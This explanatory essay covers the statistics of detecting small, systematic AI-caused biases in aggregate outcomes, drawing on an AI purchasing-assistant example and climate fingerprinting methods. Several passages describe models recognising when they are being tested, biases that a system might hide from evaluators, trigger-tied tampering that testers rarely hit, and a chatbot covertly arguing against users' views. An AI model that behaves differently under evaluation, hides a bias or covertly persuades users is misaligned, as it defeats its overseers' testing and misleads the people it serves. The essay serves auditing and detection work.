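# Detecting a small, systematic AI-caused effect in aggregate outcomes

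## What is a small systematic effect, and why look for it in totals?

A small systematic effect is a change in outcomes that is slight in any single case but in the same direction in every case. Examples are a medicine that raises the risk of heart attack by a tenth of a percentage point and a shop scale that reads two grams heavy. Nobody could find either effect by studying one patient or one weighing, because some patients have heart attacks anyway and bags of flour vary slightly in weight. Drug regulators, factory engineers, auditors and climate scientists therefore look for small effects in totals and averages over many cases.

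Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem. A system that takes part in millions of decisions could push their outcomes slightly in one direction even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

### One order and a million orders

Suppose several thousand firms order supplies through the same AI purchasing assistant. Usually one supplier is clearly better on price, quality or delivery, and the assistant picks it. Sometimes suppliers A and B are equally good overall. An unbiased assistant would pick A in 50% of these cases, but this one picks A in 51%.

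The extra percentage point is a *systematic bias*, a deviation that pushes outcomes the same way each time. *Random error* tips individual orders toward A or B but favours neither in the long run. It can come from, for example, the wording of a request or chance in how a language model generates its answer. It makes A's share vary from week to week even without a bias, and this variation is the *background noise*. The *baseline* is the 50% share that A would get without the bias. The *exposure* is the number of balanced decisions the assistant has made.

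An auditor who examines one order in which the assistant picked A learns almost nothing about whether it is biased. Either A or B would have been a defensible choice, and the biased assistant is only 1.02 times as likely to pick A as an unbiased one. An auditor who initially thought bias was 50% likely would therefore raise that estimate to only 50.5%.

In a total, the bias grows faster than the random noise. Write N for the number of independent balanced decisions, δ (delta) for the bias per decision and σ (sigma) for the standard deviation of one decision, the usual measure of random spread. Counting a pick of A as 1 and a pick of B as 0 gives δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5. The bias adds up across decisions, so A gets an expected surplus of N × δ orders. Random errors fall on both sides and largely cancel. Their variances add up to N × σ², so the typical fluctuation in the total is σ × √N. The bias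 equals this fluctuation when N × δ = σ × √N, or N = (σ/δ)², which is 2,500 here.

| Balanced decisions | Expected surplus for A | Typical noise (one standard deviation) | Surplus divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

At 2,500 decisions, the bias is still no bigger than an ordinary fluctuation. Suppose the auditor raises an alarm if A wins more than 1,291 of them. An unbiased assistant would cross that line by luck about 5% of the time, causing a *false alarm*. The biased assistant would cross it only about a quarter of the time. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there, so the power here is about 25%. The auditor would see nothing unusual the other three quarters of the time and might wrongly clear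 the assistant. Larger samples raise the power, and the auditor can use a sample-size formula to calculate by how much in advance.

A study with too little data can easily miss a small effect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked whether forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, drifted toward the answers of language models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Across 179 questions, the estimated drift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the analysis had only about a 23% chance of detecting a drift as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro estimates that detecting it reliably would have taken about 500 questions. The result is therefore compatible with either no influence or a meaningful one.

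Exposure to AI is often hard to measure. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most knowledge of AI use comes from the platforms' own logs, which cover only active users. They compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. People who never open a chatbot may still be exposed to AI, for example when their insurer uses it to decide their claims. In the purchasing example, supplier B loses orders whether or not anyone at B has heard of the assistant.

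### Many copies, one bias

Human buyers have leanings too. What AI changes is how those leanings add up.

Suppose 1,000 human buyers each make 1,000 balanced decisions between A and B, and each buyer leans by one percentage point, roughly half of them toward A and half toward B. Each buyer's lean shifts about 10 orders, but the leans mostly offset one another. The net shift is around 316 orders, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary noise of 500 orders. If 1,000 copies of one assistant made the decisions instead, and every copy leaned toward A by the same one percentage point, the shift would be 10,000 orders.

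Real buyers fall between these extremes, since they read the same trade press and see the same advertisements. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters (0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly). The errors of three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a mean correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions with known outcomes. All three models also overestimated, on average, how likely events were to happen.

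So the errors may not cancel even when firms buy their assistants from competing developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models coincided more, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem.

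How much of this agreement counts as excessive is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* argues that any answer depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. The one-third figure assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong answer. If one wrong answer is much more plausible than the others, unrelated models would tend to choose it too, so shared errors are weaker evidence of shared origins. Supplier B still loses the same orders, whatever the reason for the agreement.

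Correlation also makes the √N rule above inaccurate, because the rule assumes independent decisions. If a thousand firms submit near-identical requests and one model answers them all in the same way, the resulting orders carry much less information than a thousand independent ones, and the noise in the total is larger than σ × √N.

### Why not just test the model?

An obvious objection is that testers can find a bias like this without monitoring real-world outcomes. In *AI Integrity*, a report on deliberate tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank broad ideological bias as the least worrying kind of subversion because evaluators can uncover it "simply by prompting the model repeatedly". The same reasoning applies to the purchasing assistant. A tester could write 10,000 balanced cases, run each one twice with the suppliers' names swapped, and count how often the assistant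 picks each supplier. The swap provides the baseline, market noise doesn't affect the result, and the tester can find the bias before it causes harm.

Researchers have done almost exactly this. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) had AI agents choose among eight products in a mock online shop, with positions, prices and ratings shuffled at random. All three of the main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned toward the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 toward the middle two. Song, Park and colleagues (*Source Preference in the Wild*, 2026) came closer still to the invented case. They gave 12 models real web-search results for shopping, hotels and academic papers, then compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, rotating the lists so that each item appeared once in every position. Every model favoured some websites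 and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Among the websites that appeared most often, the median preferred site had a selection rate 15 percentage points above that of an average website, and the median avoided site had one 18 points below.

These effects are far larger than one point. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior (2025)* describes another set of shopping experiments, in which human choices moved by 4 to 10 points in response to order, ratings, price and nudges, while those of some AI agents moved by more than 90. Detecting biases of that size doesn't require large totals. If the purchasing assistant's bias were 15 points, it would match the noise after about 11 decisions.

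If a bias appears in every context, a firm should test the model for it before looking for its effect in aggregate outcomes. Testing is less reliable when the bias depends on context, when the model can distinguish a test from real use, or when the harm comes from how people use the output.

A model's preference can be strong in one context and nearly absent in another. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, presented models with equivalent products under different sellers' names. The models picked the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. A tester who used only groceries would have found almost no effect. The models' stated preferences also differed, sometimes widely, from those they showed when choosing. Khan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to resemble actual deployment closely.

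The choice of test products can also mislead. *Incumbent Advantage (2026)* describes brand preferences that were nearly absolute when products were otherwise identical but vanished once quality differed at all. If bias follows that pattern, a test that used only identical products could overstate it in everyday orders. Song and colleagues found a bias that persisted when quality differed. When a worse item from a preferred website competed with a better one from an avoided website, and the agent took just one of them, it took the worse item 68% of the time. A test that used only identical products would miss these most serious errors, in which the agent picks the worse item.

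Test results also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. Someone who deliberately tampers with a model can also tie the bias to a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit, which Banerjee and Aarne treat as much harder to detect.

A newer worry is that models can recognize when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Models also don't reliably mention that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests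 from real use by examining the internal activity of six models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of this distinction. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would be unreliable.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites work in which adding or deleting a model's remarks about being tested barely changed its answers. An accidental lean toward supplier A would probably still show up in a test, but a lean that the system had some reason to hide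 might not.

Outcomes also depend on the people using the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios to assess, some with the help of a language model and some with whatever they would normally use. On their own, the models, now several generations old, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the comparison group. They left out symptoms and did not always take up correct suggestions. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this failure.

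A slant that is obvious in tests can also have little effect on aggregate outcomes. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Anyone who tested that chatbot would have found the slant at once. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a broader version of this mismatch, in which AI systems out-argue expert humans in studies but there is no evidence so far of comparable persuasion elsewhere. Testing a model can measure its slant, but the effect on aggregate outcomes has to be measured separately, in real use.

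### Detection, attribution and misalignment

Suppose A has won 510,000 of a million balanced orders. That is 20 standard deviations above the baseline, so luck is not a plausible explanation. This is *detection*, meaning that the outcome differs from its baseline by more than noise would explain.

*Attribution* means showing which cause produced the difference, and it takes more evidence than detecting the difference. The cases may never have been evenly balanced, because A answers the phone faster and no firm records that. Purchasing managers may also overrule the assistant in A's favour. To rule out these explanations, an investigator needs either a comparison, such as similar firms that buy without the assistant, or a pattern in the orders that only the assistant would produce.

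Even a firm finding that the assistant caused the surplus would not show that it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It might have an *ordinary bug*, an unintended fault that serves no goal of the system. If the software lists suppliers alphabetically and the model tends to pick from the top, A gains even though the model has no preference for A. Training can also create a preference by accident. Song and colleagues found that when one website supplied the better item more often in the training examples, agents learned to favour the website itself.

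Whether a bias counts as misalignment or a mistake depends partly on definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reserves "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and calls it a mistake when the system did not know. The paper defines knowing broadly enough to include a learned "instinctive" bias, so a trained-in preference for supplier A might qualify as misalignment, while the effect of an alphabetical list would not. Counting more orders cannot identify the cause, since an alphabetical list, a training accident and a concealed aim could all produce the same total of 510,000.

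## How many cases does it take to see a small bias?

With 2,500 balanced decisions, the auditor of the purchasing assistant had about a 25% chance of detecting its bias. To have a good chance, the auditor would need roughly eight times as many decisions, or about 20,000. This estimate comes from a short formula that researchers use to plan clinical trials and opinion surveys. The formula also shows why auditors working with real data often need far more decisions than that.

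### The formula

The auditor first has to decide how often to tolerate a false alarm and how often to catch a real bias. By convention, many researchers accept false alarms 5% of the time (the *significance level*) and aim to catch a real bias 80% of the time (the *power*). An auditor can choose other values, and one who watches thousands of outcomes at once needs a stricter threshold than 5%.

Suppose the auditor has N independent balanced decisions and knows that an unbiased assistant would pick A in 50% of them. The measured share will miss the true share by chance, typically by σ/√N, which statisticians call the *standard error*. Chance alone carries a measured share more than 1.96 standard errors from its true value, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. The auditor therefore draws one alarm line 1.96 standard errors above 50% and another the same distance below. (The alarm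 at 1,291 orders looked only for a surplus for A, so its line could sit a little closer, at 1.645.)

If the true share lay exactly on the upper line, half of all samples would fall short of it and the power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line. The bias δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors in all:

δ = 2.80 × σ/√N, which gives N = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

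With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the auditor needs about 19,600 decisions. The alarm lines then stand at 49.3% and 50.7%.

A known baseline is a luxury, though. If the auditor has to measure it in a second group, such as orders that firms placed without the assistant, both shares contain sampling error and the two variances add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), so the requirement becomes:

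N per group = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

Detecting a 1-point bias near 50% takes about 39,000 decisions in each group. The total is four times the number needed when the baseline is known.

| Bias | Decisions needed if the 50% baseline is known | Decisions needed per group if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 390 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2 million | 3.9 million |

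The number of cases needed is proportional to 1/δ², so a bias one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many cases. Large effects therefore take few cases to detect. In *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent, and a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would lean toward at each decision. The lean shifted the specialists' analytical choices by 72 percentage points, and 50 people were more than enough to establish that effect. Two other effects in the same trial, estimated at 17 and 23 points, missed the 5% significance level, and a 1-point shift would have been undetectable.

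### When only totals are visible

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows which decisions the assistant made. Often nobody outside the buying firms knows this, and the only public figures are market totals.

If the assistant handles a tenth of balanced purchases and human buyers split the rest evenly, A's overall share rises from 50% to 50.1%. This shift is a tenth of the assistant's bias, so the auditor needs a hundred times as many purchases, about 2 million against a known baseline or 3.9 million per group without one. If the assistant handles a fraction f of the purchases, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/f².

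This is *dilution*, and it can happen more than once. Market totals also mix balanced purchases with those where one supplier was plainly better. If only one purchase in ten is balanced, the shift in the total shrinks again, to 0.01 points, and the requirement grows to nearly 200 million purchases, even if A and B split the unbalanced ones evenly. Recording which orders went through the assistant, and which of those were balanced, would bring the requirement back to 19,600. For small effects, labels like these usually help more than additional data.

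### Outcomes that vary a lot

The other quantity in the formula is σ, the spread of a single outcome. A choice between two suppliers has only two possible outcomes, so σ can't exceed 0.5. When the outcome is the amount a person spends, σ has no such limit.

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large US retailers and financial firms, at a total cost of $2.8 million. The conditions were close to ideal because the experiments randomised who could see the advertisements, the researchers could link individuals to their purchases (including in-store purchases for the retailers), and the median campaign reached over a million people.

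A typical retailer's campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, so 35 cents would be a 5% increase. But the standard deviation of spending was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The effect is therefore less than 0.005 standard deviations, and by the formula above, detecting it takes about 720,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss it 74% of the time.

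Firms want to know how much their advertising earned, not only whether it did anything. The relevant measure is the *confidence interval*, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. In the median experiment, the 95% interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide, and the version published two years later, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), gives a similar figure. With an interval that wide, a firm with an estimated return of 25% might really have lost 25% or made 75%. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

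Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Their findings for the large firms they studied apply fairly directly to AI, since an assistant that raised shoppers' spending by a few per cent would have the same kind of effect on the data.

An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a less variable outcome. In the purchasing example, a 1-point bias gives A 2% more orders, and an auditor who counts orders needs 19,600 decisions to detect it. An auditor who added up A's revenue instead would need about 2 million decisions if revenue per decision varied as much as the retailers' sales, with a standard deviation ten times the mean.

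### Why small studies exaggerate

An underpowered study usually misses the effect. When it does find something, the estimate is almost certain to be too large.

In the 2,500-decision audit, the alarm went off only if A won more than 1,291 orders. Any audit that raised the alarm would therefore report a bias of at least 1.7 points, although the true bias is 1 point. The average estimate among these audits is about 2.25 points. Lewis and Rao describe the same overestimation in weak advertising experiments and credit the statisticians Gelman and Carlin with the name "exaggeration factor", which here is about 2.25. With 19,600 decisions it would be about 1.13, because most samples would raise the alarm and those that overstate the bias by chance would no longer dominate the average.

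No one needs to have cheated for this to happen. It's enough that people publish or act on significant results and shelve the others.

The exaggeration also makes the finding harder to confirm. A second auditor who assumed the bias was 2.25 points would calculate that about 3,900 decisions are enough to detect it. Because the true bias is 1 point, a study of that size would have only a 24% chance of detecting it. If the study missed the bias, the firm might conclude that the first audit was a false alarm, when it had only overstated the bias's size.

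### What a survey would need to see covert persuasion

Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski measured an AI effect that we can use in the formula in their field experiment on covert persuasion. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued covertly, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

The 1-point covert effect and the 21-point open effect come from a yes-or-no question about the economic policy under discussion. In standard deviations of attitude, eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. The open effect is therefore about 11 times the covert one in standard deviations but 21 times in points, and rounding explains only part of the difference. The covert effect is small on both scales, but the sample needed to detect it depends on which scale a survey uses.

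The covert estimate is also very uncertain. If the 3,160 participants were split equally, each group had about 1,050 people, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of roughly 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimate. The 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, which includes both zero and effects three times the estimate. Adjusting for participants' opinions before the experiment would narrow the interval, but it would exclude zero only if their answers before and after correlated at more than about 0.9, which is high for political attitudes.

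Even the top of that interval, 0.12, is only a third of the effect of one open conversation. So the experiment gives good evidence that covert persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion, but little evidence about whether the covert effect was 1 point, 3 points or none.

For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the formula simplifies to N = 15.7/d² per group, where d is the effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personal stories co-written with an AI make distant policy risks feel closer. It aimed for 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23 with 80% power, close to the 297 the formula gives. Detecting the covert effect of 0.034 would take about 13,600 people per group, and detecting the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would take about 120. A 1-point shift on the yes-or-no question would take about 39,000 per group, the same as for the purchasing assistant.

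Interviewing the same people twice greatly reduces the sample needed. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.8, most of the variation between people drops out, and the requirement falls from 13,600 to about 4,900 people per group.

All of these figures assume that the researchers know who used the persuasive chatbot, which an ordinary opinion poll doesn't show. Suppose a pollster interviewed 1,000 people before the chatbot's launch and another 1,000 afterwards, and the entire population had used it and moved by 1 point. The pollster would have about a 7% chance of finding a significant change, compared with 5% if opinion hadn't moved at all. If only a tenth of the population had used the chatbot, the average shift would fall to 0.1 points, and the required sample would rise to 3.9 million people per poll.

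A shift of 1 point could still matter in a close vote, and it is about the size of the effects that political campaigns have. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by an estimated 0.7 points, a result statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same paper contains a more useful null result. Its researchers measured whether conversations with a language model changed people's political positions. When they had not instructed the model to argue for a side, they found no effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance would be worth caring about. By contrast, a null result from the two polls of 1,000 would rule out almost nothing.

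### Harms that almost never happen

An auditor looking for a rare harm may find no cases. Suppose a medical chatbot has had 10,000 conversations and none has led to serious injury. The true rate of injury may well be above zero. If the chance of injury per conversation is p, the chance of n conversations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If there are no events in n cases, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For the chatbot, that limit is 3 in 10,000, a rate that would still mean 30,000 injuries over 100 million conversations.

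*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

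That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of crossing the alarm line. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles.

Effects on more frequent outcomes are easier to detect. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and showing a 20% reduction in them takes 161 million miles. By the end of 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had logged 170.7 million miles without a human driver, which is more than the distance needed for injuries but less than the 275 million miles needed for deaths.

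Kalra and Paddock call even these numbers optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a developer who needed decades to collect the miles would be comparing its cars with an outdated rate.

For rare harms, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of events, not the number of cases. Suppose an AI system doubled the risk of some injury from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Detecting this would take about 2.4 million cases per group, yet the two groups would have only about 24 and 47 injuries to compare. If doctors failed to report a dozen of the injuries in the second group, most of the evidence would be lost.

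### When more data stop helping

Every requirement so far, however large, has been finite, but this depends on cases being independent. In markets, health and public opinion, they rarely are. A rumour that supplier B is in financial trouble may shift thousands of close decisions toward supplier A in the same month, whether or not the assistant is biased. A news story can similarly shift survey answers.

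Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two decisions. The variance of the average of N decisions combines the N individual variances, each σ², with N(N − 1) shared terms, each ρσ², and divides the sum by N². This simplifies to:

variance of the average = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not.

Take ρ = 0.001, which nobody would notice in individual orders. Learning that one order went to A would raise the probability that another one did from 50% to 50.05%. The standard deviation of A's share nevertheless stops falling at about 1.6 points:

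| Decisions | Noise in A's share if decisions are independent | Noise if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 points | 2.24 points |
| 10,000 | 0.50 points | 1.66 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 1.59 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 1.58 points |

However many orders the auditor collects, they contain no more information than 1,000 independent ones. A 1-point bias would trigger an alarm about 10% of the time, and roughly one in twenty of those alarms would wrongly indicate a bias toward B. The surplus of 10,000 orders in a million would be 0.6 standard deviations above the baseline, compared with 20 if the orders were independent. To detect the bias with 80% power from a single total, the auditor would need the correlation between orders, ρ, to be below about 0.00005, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish that about a real market.

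More months of data might solve this, but more orders from the same month won't. If each month's shock were independent of the others, about 20 months of data would give 80% power. Many shocks last longer than a month, however, so the wait could be longer. Climate scientists face a similar wait when trying to detect a growing trend, and they call it the time of emergence.

The other solution is a comparison group. If a rumour about B affects firms with and without the assistant equally, its effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's share from the other's, and the number of decisions needed returns to about 39,000 per group. If the rumour affects the groups differently, the part that doesn't cancel sets a new lower limit on the bias the auditor can detect, however many decisions they collect.

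The two groups also have to be alike in other respects, and the smaller the effect, the more closely they have to match. Lewis and Rao describe an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 when it leads to a purchase, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the advertiser shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, the difference between viewers and non-viewers will be about 600 times the effect of the advertisement. Firms that adopt an AI purchasing assistant may also have already preferred supplier A, and a larger sample would not remove the bias this causes.

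## What can stand in for a world without the AI?

To measure how much the purchasing assistant changed supplier A's share, an auditor needs to know what the share would have been without the assistant. Climate scientists have a harder version of this problem, because they want to know how much people have warmed the Earth and can't observe an Earth without people. They rely on computer models of the climate. Nobody has a comparable model of the economy, so only part of their method carries over to AI.

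### Patterns and control runs

Different causes often leave different patterns, which climate scientists call *fingerprints*. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer above it. Santer's *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* describes how scientists predicted this with a simple climate model in 1967 and how weather balloons and satellites have since confirmed it. Temperatures at several heights therefore help researchers tell the two causes apart.

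Climate researchers run a model with one cause switched on, such as greenhouse gases, to find the pattern that cause should produce. They also run it with no outside causes changing, sometimes for more than a thousand simulated years. In such a *control run*, temperatures still vary because of the internal motions of the air and oceans, and this variation is the background noise. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, took 40 overlapping 35-year pieces from a 426-year control run. Each piece showed how far temperatures can drift in 35 years without any change in outside causes.

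The researchers then fit the observations to the predicted patterns:

y = Xβ + u

Here y is the list of observed changes at different places, heights or times. Each column of X is the predicted pattern of one cause, β (beta) gives the number that multiplies each pattern to match the observations, and u is noise. The noise covariance C comes from the control run. It is a table of how much each entry in u varies and how strongly the entries vary together.

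A cause counts as detected if the confidence interval for its β excludes zero. For attribution, the interval should also include 1, meaning the effect is about as large as the model predicted, and researchers have to rule out other explanations. Allen and Tett point out that ruling out every conceivable alternative is logically impossible, so researchers use physics to narrow the list to a few candidates.

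The method can separate causes that partly cancel, whereas a single global total shows only their net effect. In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the roughly 1.2°C of warming between the late 19th century and 2010–2020. Greenhouse gases contributed between 1.70 and 2.11°C. Aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, offset 0.42 to 0.89°C of that, and natural causes contributed almost nothing.

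### Giving the quiet places more weight

It seems natural to look for an effect where it is largest. Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, showed that it's better to look where the effect is large compared with the noise. The *optimal fingerprint* is the predicted pattern multiplied by the inverse of C, which gives noisy places less weight. The corresponding estimate of β is:

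β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

With one cause and independent noise, this reduces to a weighted average. Suppose a model predicts a change of 2 units in one place, where the noise has a standard deviation of 4, and a change of 1 unit in another, where the standard deviation is 0.5. If researchers fit the pattern to both places without weights, the expected β of 1 is 0.6 times its standard error, and they will very likely miss the effect. With Hasselmann's weights, it is 2.06 times its standard error, slightly above the usual threshold of 1.96. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second place, even though the predicted change there is half as large.

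Researchers also have to choose the pattern before they look at the data. Suppose they have 1,000 independent readings, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the true effect is 4 standard deviations along one pattern. Anyone who tests for that pattern will probably find the effect. Someone who doesn't know the pattern can only test whether the readings are unusually large overall. By chance, the sum of their squares would be about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the effect would add only 16.

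The weak point is the estimate of C, the noise covariance. The global analysis by Li and colleagues used 696 observed values, so C has more than 240,000 distinct entries. They estimated it from 181 control segments of 70 years each, taken from 29 simulations. With so few segments, some patterns hardly appear in the control data and look almost free of noise. The optimal weighting then gives these patterns more weight, and researchers may report a detection that comes from a flaw in the model.

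To remedy this, Allen and Tett kept only the patterns that vary most in the control run and then applied a *residual consistency test*. The researcher subtracts the fitted effects from the observations and checks whether what remains looks like control-run noise. With 20 patterns kept and two causes fitted, the squared residuals, each divided by its expected variance, should add up to about 18. A sum above 29 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time and would suggest the model understates natural variability.

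Allen and Tett acknowledge that their test can miss one kind of model error. If the real climate had a slow natural swing that the model lacked, and the swing's pattern matched the predicted human effect, the regression would count the swing as human influence and the residuals would still look normal.

### McKitrick's criticism and the replies

In 2021, the economist Ross McKitrick criticized Allen and Tett's mathematics. They had used a standard theorem to show that their estimate was unbiased and as precise as possible. McKitrick objected that they had left out one of the theorem's conditions, that the noise must be unrelated to the patterns in X. If the regression omits a cause whose pattern resembles that of an included cause, this condition fails, and the regression attributes the effects of both to the included one.

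McKitrick also argued that a short control run can't provide a reliable C, and that Allen and Tett never stated precisely what their residual test was testing. Another objection was that control runs come from models with a built-in sensitivity to greenhouse gases, so they don't represent a world in which those gases have no effect. McKitrick (2022) later criticised total least squares, a common correction for noise in the predicted patterns. It is meant to remove a downward bias, but McKitrick argues that it usually introduces an upward one, which can be at least as large.

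Part of this criticism is correct. Li and colleagues accept that "optimal" is a misnomer when researchers have to estimate C, and that the older confidence intervals were too narrow. When they applied an older method to recent data, it appeared to detect a natural influence on global temperature that their corrected method did not. But the corrected method still attributed 1.01 to 1.25°C of warming to people. The estimates of β can also remain unbiased when C is wrong, as long as the control run is independent of the observations, although they are no longer the most precise estimates possible.

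A related danger is that two series that both rise over time can appear connected even when they are unrelated. Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022), in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, compared observed global temperatures with simulations from 13 climate models and concluded that the attribution is very likely not spurious in this way. They also developed a way to estimate the uncertainty without control runs.

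How confident we should be still depends on how large the noise is. Given the natural variability in most models, the chance that the observed warming arose naturally is extremely small. Sippel (2021) notes that in some models with high variability, the trend is only about twice the standard deviation. If those models are right, natural variability is still highly unlikely to explain much of the warming, but it can't be ruled out.

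The dispute doesn't overturn the main finding that humans are warming the climate, but it does give good reason to distrust the narrower error bars. McKitrick's point about omitted causes matters most for AI, because no statistical correction can deal with a cause that nobody has thought of. Climate scientists have a short list of things that can warm the planet, while an auditor of purchasing decisions would have to consider prices, strikes, delivery times, sales staff and much else.

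### How long a growing effect stays hidden

In 2012, the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton studied the *time of emergence*, the time after which a growing effect can be distinguished from background noise. This time depends heavily on the location studied.

In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) imagined that scientists had begun measuring atmospheric temperatures with modern accuracy in 1860. Human-caused cooling of the stratosphere would have been detectable by about 1885, or by 1894 with measurements from northern mid-latitudes alone. Warming of the lower atmosphere becomes detectable only in the second half of the 20th century, partly because natural and human patterns look more alike there, according to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*.

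A similar exercise for the ozone layer shows that an effect can be detectable in one part of a system while noise still obscures it in the total. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, used 16 simulations that differed only in their starting conditions. The average of the simulations gave the effect of outside causes, and the differences between them gave the noise. If accurate monitoring had begun in 1950, ozone loss in the upper stratosphere over the tropics would have been distinguishable from the noise by 1957. The loss was larger elsewhere, but the noise over the tropics was exceptionally low. In the total amount of ozone overhead, natural variability was at least twice the loss at every latitude throughout the 1950s.

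Guan and colleagues also removed the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle, a known source of variation. When they left it in, the earliest detection moved from 1957 to 1963. All these dates come from models, although the simulated variability in the upper stratosphere closely matches satellite measurements from 2005 to 2014.

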